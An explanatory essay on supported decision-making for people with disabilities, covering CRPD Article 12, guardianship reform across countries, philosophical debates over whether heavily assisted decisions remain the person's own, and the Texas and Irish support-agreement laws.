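# Supported decision-making in disability rights and what its safeguards suggest for AI assistants

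## What supported decision-making is and what it replaces

Supported decision-making is an arrangement in which a person with a disability keeps the legal power to make her own decisions and chooses people, called supporters, to help her. Supporters may explain the options, talk through the consequences, tell others what she has decided or help carry out the decision. The arrangement matters most to people with intellectual disabilities, dementia, brain injuries or psychosocial disabilities (the UN's term for disabilities that accompany mental health conditions). Its basis in international law is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. A growing number of countries have also written it into their own statutes. Its advocates want it to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else, usually a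 guardian, makes legally binding decisions for the person.

### One lease under guardianship and with support

Suppose a woman with an intellectual disability wants to rent a flat near her sister but is under plenary guardianship, in which a court or public authority hands all or nearly all of a person's legal decisions to a guardian. A relative may have asked for the order, and the court may have made it over her objection. Some people do not even know they have a guardian, according to Buchanan and Uldry's *Legal capacity* (2024), a report for the European Disability Forum. Her signature on the lease has no legal effect. The guardian decides whether she moves, based on what would be good for her, and may well choose a group home. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017), by Catalina Devandas Aguilar, describes this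 loss of control as extending from entering into contracts to choosing where and with whom to live.

Partial guardianship is milder in law. The woman could still buy her groceries, and the guardian would take over larger matters such as the lease. In practice, these orders tend to restrict the rest of a person's life too, according to *Article 12 CRPD* (2018), a chapter in an Oxford University Press commentary on the treaty. Buchanan and Uldry report that many people under partial guardianship in Hungary have little chance to act for themselves in any area.

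Now suppose she has a supporter, her sister, and no guardian. Devandas Aguilar, reviewing national laws for the UN Human Rights Council, found that they generally let supporters do four things, and a lease involves all of them. The sister helps her get and understand information about the rent, the deposit and the twelve-month term, which is hard to end early. They weigh the alternatives by going through her budget and what happens if she falls behind. If the letting agent finds her speech hard to follow, the sister passes on what she has said. Afterwards the sister helps her carry out the decision by setting up the monthly payment. The woman signs the lease, so the tenancy is hers, and so is the debt if she does not pay. If her sister tells her the flat is too noisy, she can still take it, and she can also drop her sister as a supporter.

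Actual laws often fall between these two pictures. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, has three tiers. The woman could appoint an assistant to explain and help, or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with her, or a court could appoint a representative to make specified decisions for her. Buchanan and Uldry read the last tier as a loss of her legal capacity. Devandas Aguilar had similar doubts about joint decisions when the co-decision-maker can veto what the person wants. A landlord who refuses to deal with a disabled tenant unless a relative countersigns produces much the same result as a guardianship order, without any court involvement.

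### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them with legal effect. *General comment No. 1* (2014) divides it into legal standing and legal agency. The comment is the published interpretation of Article 12 by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the independent experts who monitor the treaty. Legal standing means being recognised as a holder of rights, for example by having a birth certificate or a place on the electoral roll. Legal agency gives legal effect to what a person does with those rights. When the law restricts disabled people's legal capacity, they usually lose agency. For example, a legal system may let a man own a house but refuse to recognise his sale of it.

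Mental capacity is a person's decision-making ability, which varies between people and, in the same person, with the decision, the moment and the help available. The woman in the example may understand rent well but not understand a mortgage. Most legal systems have made some version of this ability a condition of legal capacity, so the two are easily confused, but the history of married women shows that they are different. Wives could not own property or make contracts in their own names, a condition the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called "civil death", and these restrictions did not depend on any test of their reasoning. The convention on discrimination against women was the first UN human rights treaty to use the term "legal capacity", and the CRPD was the second.

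Legislators and courts have removed legal capacity from disabled people on three grounds. Under a status approach, a diagnosis is enough, so a woman cannot sign a lease because she has Down syndrome. Under an outcome approach, someone judges her choice unreasonable, perhaps because the rent would take most of her income. Under a functional approach, an assessor examines how she reaches the decision. The best-known functional test is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales. A person fails it if she cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate her decision. The Act adds a diagnostic condition, that the inability must come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

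The functional test improved on the other two, and it has serious defenders. An assessor applies it to one decision at a time, so a woman found unable to decide about a lease can still choose her doctor. In principle, the assessor judges her reasoning without considering whether he would have made the same choice. Without the requirement of a diagnosis, the test could also apply to anybody. The psychiatrist George Szmukler and two colleagues give the example of a patient whose heart medicine makes him delirious, and other scholars mention a man who has drunk too much. The Council of Europe's *A study on the Equal Recognition before the law* (2017), prepared by the disability law centre at the National University of Ireland in Galway, places the functional approach in a first wave of human rights reform and Article 12 in a second.

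The UN Committee still rejects the test. It argues that assessors apply the test to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and it objects to taking away a basic right on the presumption that a test can measure the inner workings of a mind. The discrimination argument seems stronger. Someone who depends on carers makes her choices in front of people who can call for an assessment, whereas nobody notices when a non-disabled tenant signs a lease he has not read. A disabled person may also lose her home or her right to marry for years, while the drunk man has his legal capacity back by morning. The argument about inner workings would probably also rule out the conclusions criminal courts draw every day about what a defendant knew and intended. The Committee does not deny that some people decide less well than others, but it holds that weak decision-making skills are a reason to provide more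 help and never a reason to take the right away.

### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the minimum by reaffirming that disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. A state breaches it by refusing to register a disabled child's birth or by barring disabled people from inheriting. The wording follows the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters had in mind peoples whom colonial regimes had denied any legal personality.

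Under paragraph 2, disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". "Equal basis" means that states may still restrict legal capacity on grounds that apply to everyone, such as bankruptcy and criminal conviction, which the UN Committee mentions. They may not restrict it because of a disability, or through a rule that looks neutral but has the same effect.

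Paragraph 3 of Article 12 requires states to take appropriate measures to give disabled people access to "the support they may require in exercising their legal capacity". The article does not use the phrase "supported decision-making". The Committee applies the phrase to regimes that contain many kinds of help, while *Article 12 CRPD* reserves it for help from trusted people, which it treats as one form of support among others, such as a sign-language interpreter at the bank or a lease in plain words. Some of the disputes about the article come from this difference in vocabulary. In the Committee's view, a government must begin to provide support for exercising legal capacity as soon as it ratifies the treaty, and it cannot plead that the burden is disproportionate, as it can when it must adapt a building for disabled visitors.

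Paragraph 4 requires safeguards against abuse. Paragraph 5 covers the equal right to own or inherit property, to control one's own financial affairs and to have equal access to bank loans, mortgages and other credit, as well as protection against arbitrary loss of property. Delegates disputed this paragraph during the negotiations because several governments thought that some intellectual and psychosocial conditions justified restrictions on handling money. People who are not under guardianship also face financial restrictions. In 2025 the UN Committee criticised banks in the Dominican Republic for classing blind customers as "illiterate" and making them bring witnesses to any transaction (International Disability Alliance, *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations*, 2025).

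### What the Committee means by support

The UN issued the adopted text of *General comment No. 1* on 19 May 2014. Earlier versions with different paragraph numbers still circulate online, so anyone who cites a paragraph should check its number against the adopted text.

In paragraph 17 the UN Committee describes support as a broad term for formal and informal arrangements "of varying types and intensity". A person might choose one or more trusted people to help with certain decisions, or rely on peers, an advocate, or someone who understands her way of communicating when few others do. A bank also gives support when it explains its accounts in an understandable format, as does a notary who helps her write down in advance what she wants to happen if she later cannot express her wishes. She decides when this directive takes effect, and that should not depend on an assessment of her mental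 capacity.

Paragraph 29 adds that support must be open to everyone, including people who need a great deal of it, at little or no cost. Access should not depend on a test of mental capacity. The person may refuse, change or end the support at any time, and some people will want only equal legal status and no help. One aim of support, according to paragraph 24, is to give people enough confidence and skill to manage with less of it later, if they wish.

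Paragraph 21, the most contested part of the Committee's position, rejects "best interests" as a standard for adults. A guardian applying that standard asks what would be good for the woman, and other people can answer without her. Supporters must start from her will and preferences, meaning what she wants and values. The argument is about equality. A non-disabled tenant can rent a damp flat he cannot afford without an official checking whether the lease serves his interests, and the Committee expressly recognises the right to take risks and make mistakes. If nobody can establish the woman's wishes after significant efforts, supporters must use the best interpretation of her will and preferences, which is what she would have wanted. The treaty keeps best interests as a primary consideration for disabled children, and many governments and doctors do not accept that adults never need a best-interests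 standard.

In paragraph 27 of its 2014 general comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defined substitute decision-making by three features: a state removes someone's legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, against the person's will; and the decision-maker acts on the person's supposed best interests. The 2014 text joined these features with "and". In 2018 the Committee replaced the paragraph and wrote "or", which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *CRPD corrections and updates*, a legal commentary, called an unusual step. The change affects, for example, a guardian whom a court imposes on someone but whom the law obliges to follow that person's wishes. Under "and", this arrangement falls outside the definition because the third feature is missing. Under "or", it is substitute decision-making, and states must abolish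 it. A decision-maker whom the person appoints freely, and who follows their wishes, is permitted under either wording, provided the person keeps their legal capacity. Under paragraph 28, a state that offers support but also keeps guardianship does not comply with the Convention.

### Where the idea came from

International standards once treated guardianship as a benefit. The UN's 1971 Declaration on the Rights of Mentally Retarded Persons recognized a right to a guardian to protect a person's well-being and interests. UN principles from 1991 added a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Reforms of this kind improved procedure through expert evidence, periodic review and rights of appeal. Critics called the result "an ever more perfect and safeguarded process of loss".

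Families and advocates of people with intellectual disabilities in Canada had by then begun looking for an alternative to guardianship. British Columbia's legislature took up the idea in the 1990s with its Representation Agreement Act, which has been in force since 2000. The Act lets an adult sign an agreement naming someone to help her make decisions or to act for her, even if she could not meet the ordinary test for making a contract.

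Governments negotiated the CRPD over eight sessions between 2002 and 2006, and disability organisations took part to a degree that was new for a human rights treaty. These organisations formed the International Disability Caucus and agreed to present a single position. Many states favoured a Canadian draft that kept guardianship as a fallback. Under it, an independent authority could appoint a personal representative for someone it found unable to exercise legal capacity even with support. The Caucus rejected this. When the chair asked about extreme cases, its representative answered that support ranges from zero to 100 per cent. Asked whether 100 per cent support was simply substitution, the Caucus replied that it did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that 100 per cent would in time become 99, then 98. This makes sense as strategy, but it concedes a good deal on the chair's question,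 since at 100 per cent somebody else makes the choice.

The states settled on a text that neither permits nor prohibits substitute decision-making. Even that agreement nearly failed at the last session, when a new footnote in the draft limited "legal capacity" in Arabic, Chinese and Russian to the capacity to hold rights. Delegates removed it after heated argument. The treaty took effect in May 2008. Governments kept reading Article 12 as compatible with guardianship, and the Committee wrote its general comment to correct what it called a general misunderstanding.

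### How far reform has gone

By 2024 the CRPD had 191 parties, including the European Union, according to Buchanan and Uldry. But we can infer little about a country's guardianship law from its ratification. By the end of 2017, thirteen parties had entered reservations or declarations to limit Article 12 or related articles, among them Canada, Australia, France and Poland. Devandas Aguilar's report to the UN Human Rights Council that year identified at least 32 countries that had started or finished reforming their laws on legal capacity, though she thought most of the new laws fell short of the treaty.

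Latin America has gone furthest in abolishing guardianship. Costa Rica abolished all forms of it by statute in 2016, and Buchanan and Uldry say that Colombia, Peru and Mexico have since done the same and now guarantee supported decision-making. Whether these countries have fully abolished substitute decision-making depends on how it is defined. Devandas Aguilar includes mental health laws that allow involuntary treatment, and in 2018 *Article 12 CRPD* still held that no state had abolished substitute decision-making entirely.

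Buchanan and Uldry found that twelve European Union member states still allowed full guardianship, including France, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Nine, including Sweden and Belgium, had only partial guardianship or something similar. Austria, Czechia, Germany, Ireland, Portugal and Spain had almost abolished it, with exceptions that courts can use. The report comes from an advocacy organisation and applies the Committee's strict standard, which no member state meets. Reforms can also be reversed. Croatia ended full guardianship in 2015, but its Constitutional Court struck down parts of the family law in 2023, and parliament brought full guardianship back from January 2024.

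Judges don't always use supported decision-making, even where a good statute provides for it. Czech law has provided for it since 2014, but a 2023 report from an advisory body to the Czech ombudsman found that courts approve about 50 support agreements a year and restrict the legal capacity of up to 10,000 people. In Austria, some judges appoint representatives for people who could decide with help, because their region offers no support service. Azerbaijan's courts made at least 828 guardianship decisions in 2023, according to an earlier edition of the International Disability Alliance compilation. Figures like these count court decisions rather than people living under guardianship, and they are too incomplete to give a world total.

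The UN Committee still found fault under Article 12 in all ten sets of 2025 findings in the International Disability Alliance's September 2025 edition, which covers places as different as Finland, Viet Nam, Tuvalu and the European Union. It noted large numbers of people under guardianship in Finland, despite reforms there. In Canada it found substitute decision-making prevalent in every jurisdiction, and it singled out British Columbia, where the "deemed consent" provisions of the Mental Health Act override a person's right to supported decision-making in psychiatric care.

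## Why relying heavily on others can leave a decision one's own

The chair of the treaty negotiations asked whether 100 per cent support was simply substitution, and the question concerned more than the treaty's wording. If a supporter explains the options, works out what the person seems to want and then carries the choice through, it is fair to ask what remains of the person's own decision. Advocates of supported decision-making answer that an autonomous, or self-governing, person is one whose life follows her own wishes and values.

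The argument starts from the fact that nobody makes important decisions unaided. House buyers rely on a solicitor to read the contract. Patients rely on their doctor for nearly everything they know about an operation, and couples often can't say which of them decided to move. Many of these people would do badly if questioned on what they had signed, yet hardly anyone thinks the house or the operation was somebody else's choice.

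A decision is a person's own when it expresses her will, even if others did the reading and arithmetic. Suppose a tenant can't read her lease, so her sister explains it over several evenings, and she signs because she wants to live nearby. Her decision expresses her own will, although she needed a great deal of help to make it. Another tenant understands every clause of his lease without help but signs because his brother has threatened him, so his decision mostly expresses his brother's will.

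Whether a decision is autonomous depends on whether the help served the person's will or replaced it, so the amount of help does not settle the question by itself.

Advocates sometimes need a stronger conclusion than this. Heavy help may still make it more likely that a helper's decision replaces the person's own, and harder to notice when it does. The people in the everyday examples can also check and replace their helpers. The house buyer could hire another solicitor, and he would notice if the house lacked its garden. Some supported people can do neither. An advocate therefore has to explain how a will can belong to someone who depends on others to form it or express it, and philosophers have done this in several ways.

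### Relational autonomy

"Relational autonomy" is an umbrella term for theories that reject the picture of the autonomous person as self-sufficient. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of them in *Relational Autonomy*, a book of feminist essays from 2000. Some relational theorists claim that relationships help cause autonomy, because people learn to weigh options by being asked what they want and having their answers taken seriously. Others make the stronger claim that autonomy partly consists in standing in the right relationships. On this view, wives lacked autonomy when the law barred them from making contracts, however good their judgement was, because nobody had to act on what they decided.

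The causal claim is hard to dispute, but a critic can accept it and still insist that adults, once taught, should decide alone. Supported decision-making also needs the claim that some people need such relationships throughout their lives. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, cites the philosopher Camillia Kong for the view that relationships and dialogue promote the abilities that autonomy depends on. Craigie also cites Wayne Martin and colleagues, who suggest that other people's influence can enhance autonomy and so belongs in any system of supported decision-making.

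If relationships can build these abilities, they can also wear them away. A woman whose family has answered for her for thirty years may have few wishes she would call her own, even though nobody threatened or deceived her. Someone who holds a relational theory has to count this as a loss of autonomy, and so cannot approve of a supporter merely because the relationship is affectionate.

### The supporter as a prosthesis

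In 2009 the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compared the supporter, whom they call a trustee, to an artificial limb. When someone walks on a prosthetic leg, she is the one walking. Similarly, they argued, a trustee can do part or all of a person's thinking, by reasoning and communicating for her, without replacing her ideas with the trustee's own. The person provides her own sense of what is good, and the trustee provides whatever memory, inference or speech she lacks. They meant this account to cover even people who express themselves so little that nobody can be sure what concepts lie behind their behaviour.

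An argument from the philosophy of mind makes the comparison more plausible. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's memory if he consults it as readily as other people consult their own. If a notebook can be part of someone's thinking, perhaps a sister can be too. But unlike a notebook, a sister has her own opinion about the flat, and she may have a personal stake in the decision, such as wanting her spare room back.

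Silvers and Francis saw this danger and set strict conditions. The trustee should simulate the ability the person lacks, not substitute a different one. They compare this to sprinting, where they defend the ban on wheeled devices because a race tests running, not every fast way of getting down a track. They also wanted the trustee's personality kept out of the process, and thought the best trustee would have no personal investment in the role.

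McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, a 2023 article on medical decisions, reject both of Silvers and Francis's conditions. They see no reason to forbid the mental equivalent of wheels, because a disabled patient choosing her treatment isn't competing with anyone, as a sprinter is. Most people deliberate with others, as Silvers and Francis accept, so it seems odd to expect disabled people to decide more on their own. A trustee who only fills gaps also has to keep looking for what the person lacks instead of drawing out the person's abilities. And people tend to choose a supporter for her judgement and affection, which Silvers and Francis ask her to set aside.

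These objections are persuasive. Silvers and Francis want trustees to present alternatives energetically, which seems hard to do without using their own imagination. McCarthy and Howard prefer the image of an octopus, whose arms explore somewhat independently while the brain keeps overall control.

They propose replacing transparency with non-domination, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another when she can redirect the other's decisions without regard to what the other cares about, even if she never does. On this account a supporter may argue, suggest and persuade, but she must not be able to commit the person to anything that lacks the right connection to that person's "evaluative perspective", meaning their stable attachments, interests, aversions and goals. The person need not have reflected on these or be able to put them into words, so the standard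 covers many people whom a stricter idea of "values" would exclude.

### When abilities change

Someone with early Alzheimer's disease will probably lose abilities, and someone recovering from a stroke may regain them, so a court's ruling on their mental capacity can be out of date within months. Supporters can give more or less help as the person's abilities change, while the person remains the decision-maker. *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy* (Peterson, Karlawish and Largent, 2022) defends supported decision-making for people in this position, provided they and their supporters explicitly agree on where they need help and what kind.

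Their main example is Jane, who has moderate symptoms of dementia. Her doctor offers her aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that its maker has since discontinued. Her husband John takes notes, rings the doctor twice with questions and talks it over with her for a week at breakfast and on walks. Their daughter joins in. At the next appointment the doctor asks Jane whether she wants the drug. She glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths "It's OK", and she answers that she and her family have decided together to decline.

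Paul Appelbaum and Manuel Trachsel had argued that ordinary informed consent law can already handle supported decisions. They would probably say that Jane was informed, had help and made the choice herself. Peterson and colleagues think this may be enough for the law but leaves the ethical question open, because the deciding took place over a week and among three people.

In one respect their richer description makes it harder to argue that the decision was Jane's own. If the family decided, Jane was one of three people deciding, whereas Article 12 gives legal capacity to her alone. John's nod is also ambiguous. It could have been permission, or reassurance for a woman who had made up her mind. An observer in the consulting room could not tell which without knowing what happened on the walks, and in particular whether John would have nodded just as readily if Jane had wanted the drug.

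Some evidence suggests that people in Jane's position take a real part in such conversations. Karlawish and others interviewed people with Alzheimer's disease in a trial of the drug simvastatin, along with their "study partners", the relatives or friends who accompanied them. When their partners were involved, participants whom assessors judged unable to consent took part in decisions about the research as much as those judged able to. Taking part is less than deciding, but the finding is a reason not to assume that someone who fails a test of mental capacity has nothing to contribute.

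### Bach and Kerzner's three statuses

A legal system has to turn these ideas into rules about whose signature counts. In a 2010 paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, Bach and Kerzner proposed that everyone should keep legal capacity and exercise it through one of three "decision-making statuses." Someone might hold one status for decisions about her rent and another for surgery, and move between them as her abilities or relationships change.

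A person has legally independent status if they can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences, "by him or herself or with assistance". A woman who understands the terms of a lease once her sister has explained them is therefore legally independent, although most people would say she has support. Nobody formally represents her, and others must accept her decision as they would anyone else's.

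The supported status has a much lower threshold. At least one person who knows her well must be able to reasonably interpret her actions as expressing a will or intention that fits who she is, and take reasonable steps to give effect to it. An intention is a goal she can communicate, while a will may be just a visible wish to avoid pain or stay near certain people. Suppose the woman does not speak, but becomes calm and cheerful in her sister's street and distressed on the way back to her group home. Her sister could describe this behaviour to the letting agent, explain how it fits her history and arrange a tenancy for her. Bach and Kerzner ask whether the decision-making process as a whole is competent, rather than whether she is.

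Other people have more duties under this status. The woman can appoint her supporters, or a tribunal can do so if she cannot. Supporters must use reasonable diligence to find out her wishes and must follow the instructions in any earlier planning document she made. They must also comply with her present wishes in a way that respects her "dignity of risk", her right to take chances as others do. If her wishes do not settle a detail, they must consider how she would judge her own interests. The letting agent must accept the support she brings and provide more if he can do so without undue hardship, and the government must provide any support he cannot.

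The facilitated status applies when nobody can discern a person's present will well enough to guide the decision. She may be in a coma, or she may have lived so long among changing staff that nobody has learned how she communicates. A tribunal appoints a facilitator, unless she named one earlier. The facilitator relies on whatever he can learn of her past wishes and, if that is too little, on her best interests. If she is in this status because she has no close relationships, the state owes her help in building some, so that she can move to the supported status.

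Bach and Kerzner also set the order a tribunal must follow. It first presumes that a person is legally independent. If the evidence defeats that presumption, it then presumes that she meets the threshold for support. Before moving her to a less independent status at either stage, it must check that other people and the government have provided the help they owe her, and order them to provide it if they have not. A facilitator may never make some decisions, such as sterilisation without a medical reason. If a person in the supported status made such a decision, the tribunal would review it before it was carried out.

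The authors anticipate the objection that their supporters are substitute decision-makers under another name. They reply that Ontario's law binds a substitute to wishes the person expressed while legally capable, but not to the current wishes of someone found incapable, whereas a supporter must always be guided by the person's current wishes. This difference is real, and a court could enforce it. It matters most when the woman can say, or plainly show, what she wants. When the only guide is her mood in a particular street, her sister has to choose the flat, the rent and the length of the lease, and the woman's wishes constrain those choices much less.

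The facilitated status is harder to defend as an alternative to substitution. A tribunal can impose the facilitator, who may fall back on best interests, and either feature would probably make this substitute decision-making under the UN Committee's 2018 wording. Bach and Kerzner would answer that the facilitated person keeps her legal capacity and that nobody has declared her incapable. The Donald Beasley Institute's (2016) review of the literature on Article 12 found scholars still divided over whether such arrangements can fully replace substitution or whether substitution remains necessary as a last resort.

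### What support is for

Supporters may disagree about their job even when everyone agrees that the woman they support is the decision-maker. Craigie distinguishes two views. On the first, legal recognition and freedom from interference matter most, so a supporter should find out what the woman wants and speak up for her so that her wishes take legal effect, whatever they are. On the second, legal capacity matters because it recognises decisions that reflect a person's individuality, so a supporter may challenge her, help her work out her commitments, or build her confidence and her ability to imagine consequences.

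Suppose the woman says she wants a flat above a bar, and her sister remembers that she left her last home because of the noise. A sister who holds the non-interference view explains the lease in plain words, mentions the bar as a relevant fact, asks the woman what she wants and tells the agent her answer. A sister who thinks support should bring out the woman's individuality would probably take her to see the flat on a Friday night, remind her of the sleepless months and ask what has changed. If the wish seemed to come mostly from the agent's charm, she might also wait before calling him. The first sister would regard that delay as interference, but on the second view support does not always mean giving effect to what a person currently says.

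Craigie thinks the treaty's language of rights, freedom and choice fits non-interference better, although the phrase "will and preferences" leaves room for the other reading. Advocates of non-interference can point to the history of guardianship, in which guardians also claimed to know who people really were. A supporter who can set aside a stated wish for the sake of a truer self can bring paternalism back under the name of support.

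If someone asked a friend for help with a decision about contraception or a loan, and the friend only supplied information and wrote down the answer, most of us would think the friend had done a poor job. Withholding fuller help from disabled people would give them less than other people get. Craigie adds that if a person's memory is poor, refusing to help with it may itself impose disability on her.

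Some writers question whether impaired decision-making is a deficit that support has to make up for. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake argue that nobody understands human decision-making well and that scholars have overrated the role of logic in it. This casts doubt on whether a given impairment makes someone's decisions worse. Writers on neurodiversity, who treat conditions such as autism as differences rather than disorders, would say that an unusual way of deciding may be part of who the person is. These points are more convincing when applied to an autistic man with unusual priorities than to a woman who has forgotten this morning's conversation with her bank.

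Craigie leaves the choice open and compares six models of undue influence. As a partial solution, McCarthy and Howard suggest letting the supported person decide what sort of supporter she wants, since some people prefer a neutral assistant and others an opinionated friend. Letting her choose would settle many cases, but it doesn't help when she cannot express a view about the process, and it gives no clear answer when she asked for frank advice last month but wants her sister to keep quiet today.

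### The objection that it is a legal fiction

A critic can say that a heavily assisted decision is the supported person's own only as a legal fiction, a statement lawyers treat as true because doing so is useful, although everyone knows it is false. The supporter interprets a woman's gesture, picks an option and arranges the lease, and the decision is then legally hers. This puts her at a disadvantage, because she owes the rent and nobody examines the supporter's choice as a court might examine a guardian's.

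Leslie Francis, who helped devise the prosthesis argument, writes in *Supported Decisions as the Patient's Own?* (2021) that the "thorniest challenge" is to tell whether a supported decision really is the person's own or a concealed form of paternalism or conflict of interest. She thinks the risk grows as a person's abilities decline.

One reply is that the law attributes everyone's decisions this way, including those of a tenant who never reads his lease. That is a good reason to give the woman's signature equal force, but it does not show that her wishes influenced what she signed, which is what the critic doubts.

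Another is that the older approach has fictions of its own. In 2007, a federal appeals court in Washington considered surgery on people with intellectual disabilities who had never met the legal standard for making their own medical decisions. The opinion, by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, treated their true wishes as unknowable and approved decisions based on their best interests, although the patients had said clearly what they wanted. McCarthy and Howard use the case to show how a court can treat people as having no relevant wishes while those people are expressing them. This counts against the court's approach, but supported decision-making could still rest on a fiction too.

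McCarthy and Howard offer the most useful reply, a set of conditions for attributing a decision to the patient. She endorses a decision when her supporter can publicly justify it in terms of her own values, she has had a chance to contest both the decision and the supporter's role, and nobody can interpret her as contesting either. She must also have regular opportunities to confirm or reject the supporter, without giving reasons. This differs from substituted judgement, in which a surrogate works out what the patient would have chosen if fully informed and able to decide. A surrogate can do this without asking her anything, but a supporter must draw out her actual view and defend their reading of it before doctors, advocates and others who may challenge it.

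The last condition is weak because a person who cannot signal disagreement meets it automatically. Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie speaks very little, has written that she may be very wrong about what he experiences and may never find out. Outsiders are supposed to catch such errors, but McCarthy and Howard also ask them to defer, other things being equal, to the supporter's interpretation when a disagreement cannot be resolved. So supporters are hardest to check when people depend on them most.

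Francis wants people who expect to lose abilities to leave substantive guidance for their supporters. Peterson and colleagues add that someone with Alzheimer's disease usually has a "life vision", a broad set of goals formed over decades, and that her supporter can act as its steward. They concede that a supporter who is faithful to the person she was may be at odds with the person she is now. Such guidance is also less helpful to someone with a lifelong intellectual disability. Christine Bigby and colleagues found that relatives may be the ones who mainly shape such a person's life vision.

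In *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, Wasserman and McMahan accept that surrogates can enhance autonomy for many or most people with cognitive limitations, but not for those with the most radical limitations, such as people who lack self-consciousness. In terms of the prosthesis argument, the person must have thinking of their own for the supporter to extend. Wasserman still supported the practice. According to Cureton (2026), in *David Wasserman and Supported Decision-Making in Research*, he became a major organiser of a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health on helping people with cognitive disabilities take part in research without handing their decisions to a representative by default.

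A reasonable test is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had wanted something else. Suppose the woman had been miserable in her sister's street. If her sister would then have looked elsewhere, the lease is the woman's own decision in a sense that matters, even if her sister did all the paperwork. If her sister would have signed anyway, the critic is right, however gentle the process was. The test can't be applied to someone in a coma who left no instructions. Saying that such a person exercises legal capacity through a facilitator may protect them from a general finding of incapacity, but the facilitator made the decision and should be recorded as having made it.

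## Setting up support and working through a decision

Support usually starts informally, with a sister reading out the post or a friend coming along to the doctor. Many people never need more than that. Others find that a helper has to see a medical record, or that a bank clerk won't discuss an account with two people in the room, and then it is worth agreeing on who helps with what, and perhaps writing it down. A person and her supporters make this arrangement once and revise it as things change. They still have to work through each decision, and a good arrangement doesn't guarantee that this goes well.

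### Agreeing on the help

Peterson and colleagues describe three steps for setting up support. The person and her supporters identify the areas of life in which she needs and wants help, then the kinds of help, and then make an agreement. Their example is Jack, an oncologist with mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease, which his doctor expects to become dementia within three or four years. Jack's husband has died, he has no adult children, and he is estranged from his siblings, but he has friends whom he trusts and already turns to.

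Jack begins by naming two areas where he wants support, estate planning and a move to a retirement community that can care for him as he declines. The arrangement covers only the areas he names. Peterson and colleagues think it matters that the person asks and the supporter accepts, because this order keeps support out of areas where he doesn't want it. It also focuses the conversation on what he can do with help, whereas a guardianship petition starts from what he can't do. Doctors know that trouble with money often accompanies cognitive decline, so they might suggest that Jack add his finances to the list before he misses a bill. The group should review the list as his illness progresses, and a supporter who can't carry on may also ask for changes.

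This step goes wrong when relatives draw up the list. The signs are that the list covers nearly everything or closely follows the relatives' worries, and that the person can't say why she asked for help with, for example, her diet.

For the second step, Jack's friends offer to attend meetings, write summaries afterwards and explain the facts again whenever he has to decide something. He accepts, and asks for Yolanda's help with money and Michael's with housing. Someone with aphasia, a disorder of spoken and written language, might want pictures to point at instead. Peterson and colleagues think helpers should not force support with memory and reasoning on anyone, just as nobody makes an amputee wear a particular artificial leg, or any leg at all. In practice, helpers tend to drift towards whatever is quickest, so Michael might stop summarising the meetings and start answering for Jack. An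 observer would see the estate agent direct more and more questions to Michael, and Jack say less each time.

The third step is the agreement. It gives each supporter definite duties, shows doctors and lawyers who is responsible for what, and lets everyone plan for the years when Jack will need more help. *A Real Bucket of Worms*, a study of the views of people with dementia and their families, similarly recommends a formal framework because it would clarify the supporter's role and make it safer to share personal information. But a substantial group of the people with dementia preferred to hand some or all of their decisions to someone they trusted. A supporter should ask about this early, because a person who wants to delegate needs a power of attorney and will get little from a supported decision-making agreement.

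Peterson and colleagues argue that someone who needs help with decisions can still validly agree to that help, because choosing a helper takes less understanding than making the decisions he will help with. American law already accepts that a patient who cannot decide about her treatment at the end of life may still be able to name the person who will decide for her. Peterson and colleagues don't specify how much understanding is enough, so in doubtful cases a notary or a doctor will have to judge. The UN Committee avoids this problem by opposing any test of mental capacity for access to support, but it then needs another way to detect when someone is signing whatever her brother puts in front of her.

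Mental Health Europe's *Implementing supported decision-making*, a survey of European practice, recommends that the person first get correct information about the aim, extent and practical details of the support, in a form she can understand. If she hasn't, there are usually signs, such as being unable to name her supporter a week later or thinking the paper she signed was for the council. Another bad sign is an agreement that nobody has looked at for three years although her illness has changed.

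### What the agreement does in law

An agreement is of limited use if the bank can ignore it, and countries differ a good deal on this.

Texas became the first US state to recognise supported decision-making agreements by statute. Under the Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015), an adult with a disability chooses another adult as her supporter. They sign the agreement in front of a notary or two witnesses, who may be as young as fourteen. The standard form has yes-or-no choices for three areas: food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and money. The supporter may help her obtain information, understand her options and communicate her decision, but may not decide for her. She can attach a release that lets the supporter see her medical or school records. Either of them can end the agreement.

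Anyone who receives a copy, including a bank or a doctor, "shall rely on the agreement", and has no civil or criminal liability for doing so in good faith. This rule seems to cover less than it first appears to. The agreement records that the sister may help, so the bank has to let her sit in and explain the loan, but the Act does not require the bank to make the loan. A doctor who doubts that a patient can consent may still question her mental capacity. According to *Model Language for Supported Decision-Making Statutes* (2020), a law review article, doctors rarely do so while a patient agrees with them but may start once she disagrees. The Act also leaves out the people who need most help, because it is for adults who need assistance but whom a court would not find incapacitated, and the agreement ends when a guardian takes office.

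Ireland offers more than one kind of support agreement. Under the *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (Law Reform Commission revised text, 2015), any adult can make the lightest kind if she considers that her capacity is in question or may shortly be. She appoints another adult to help with one or more decisions about her welfare, her property or both. She can revoke the appointment, and the decisions remain hers.

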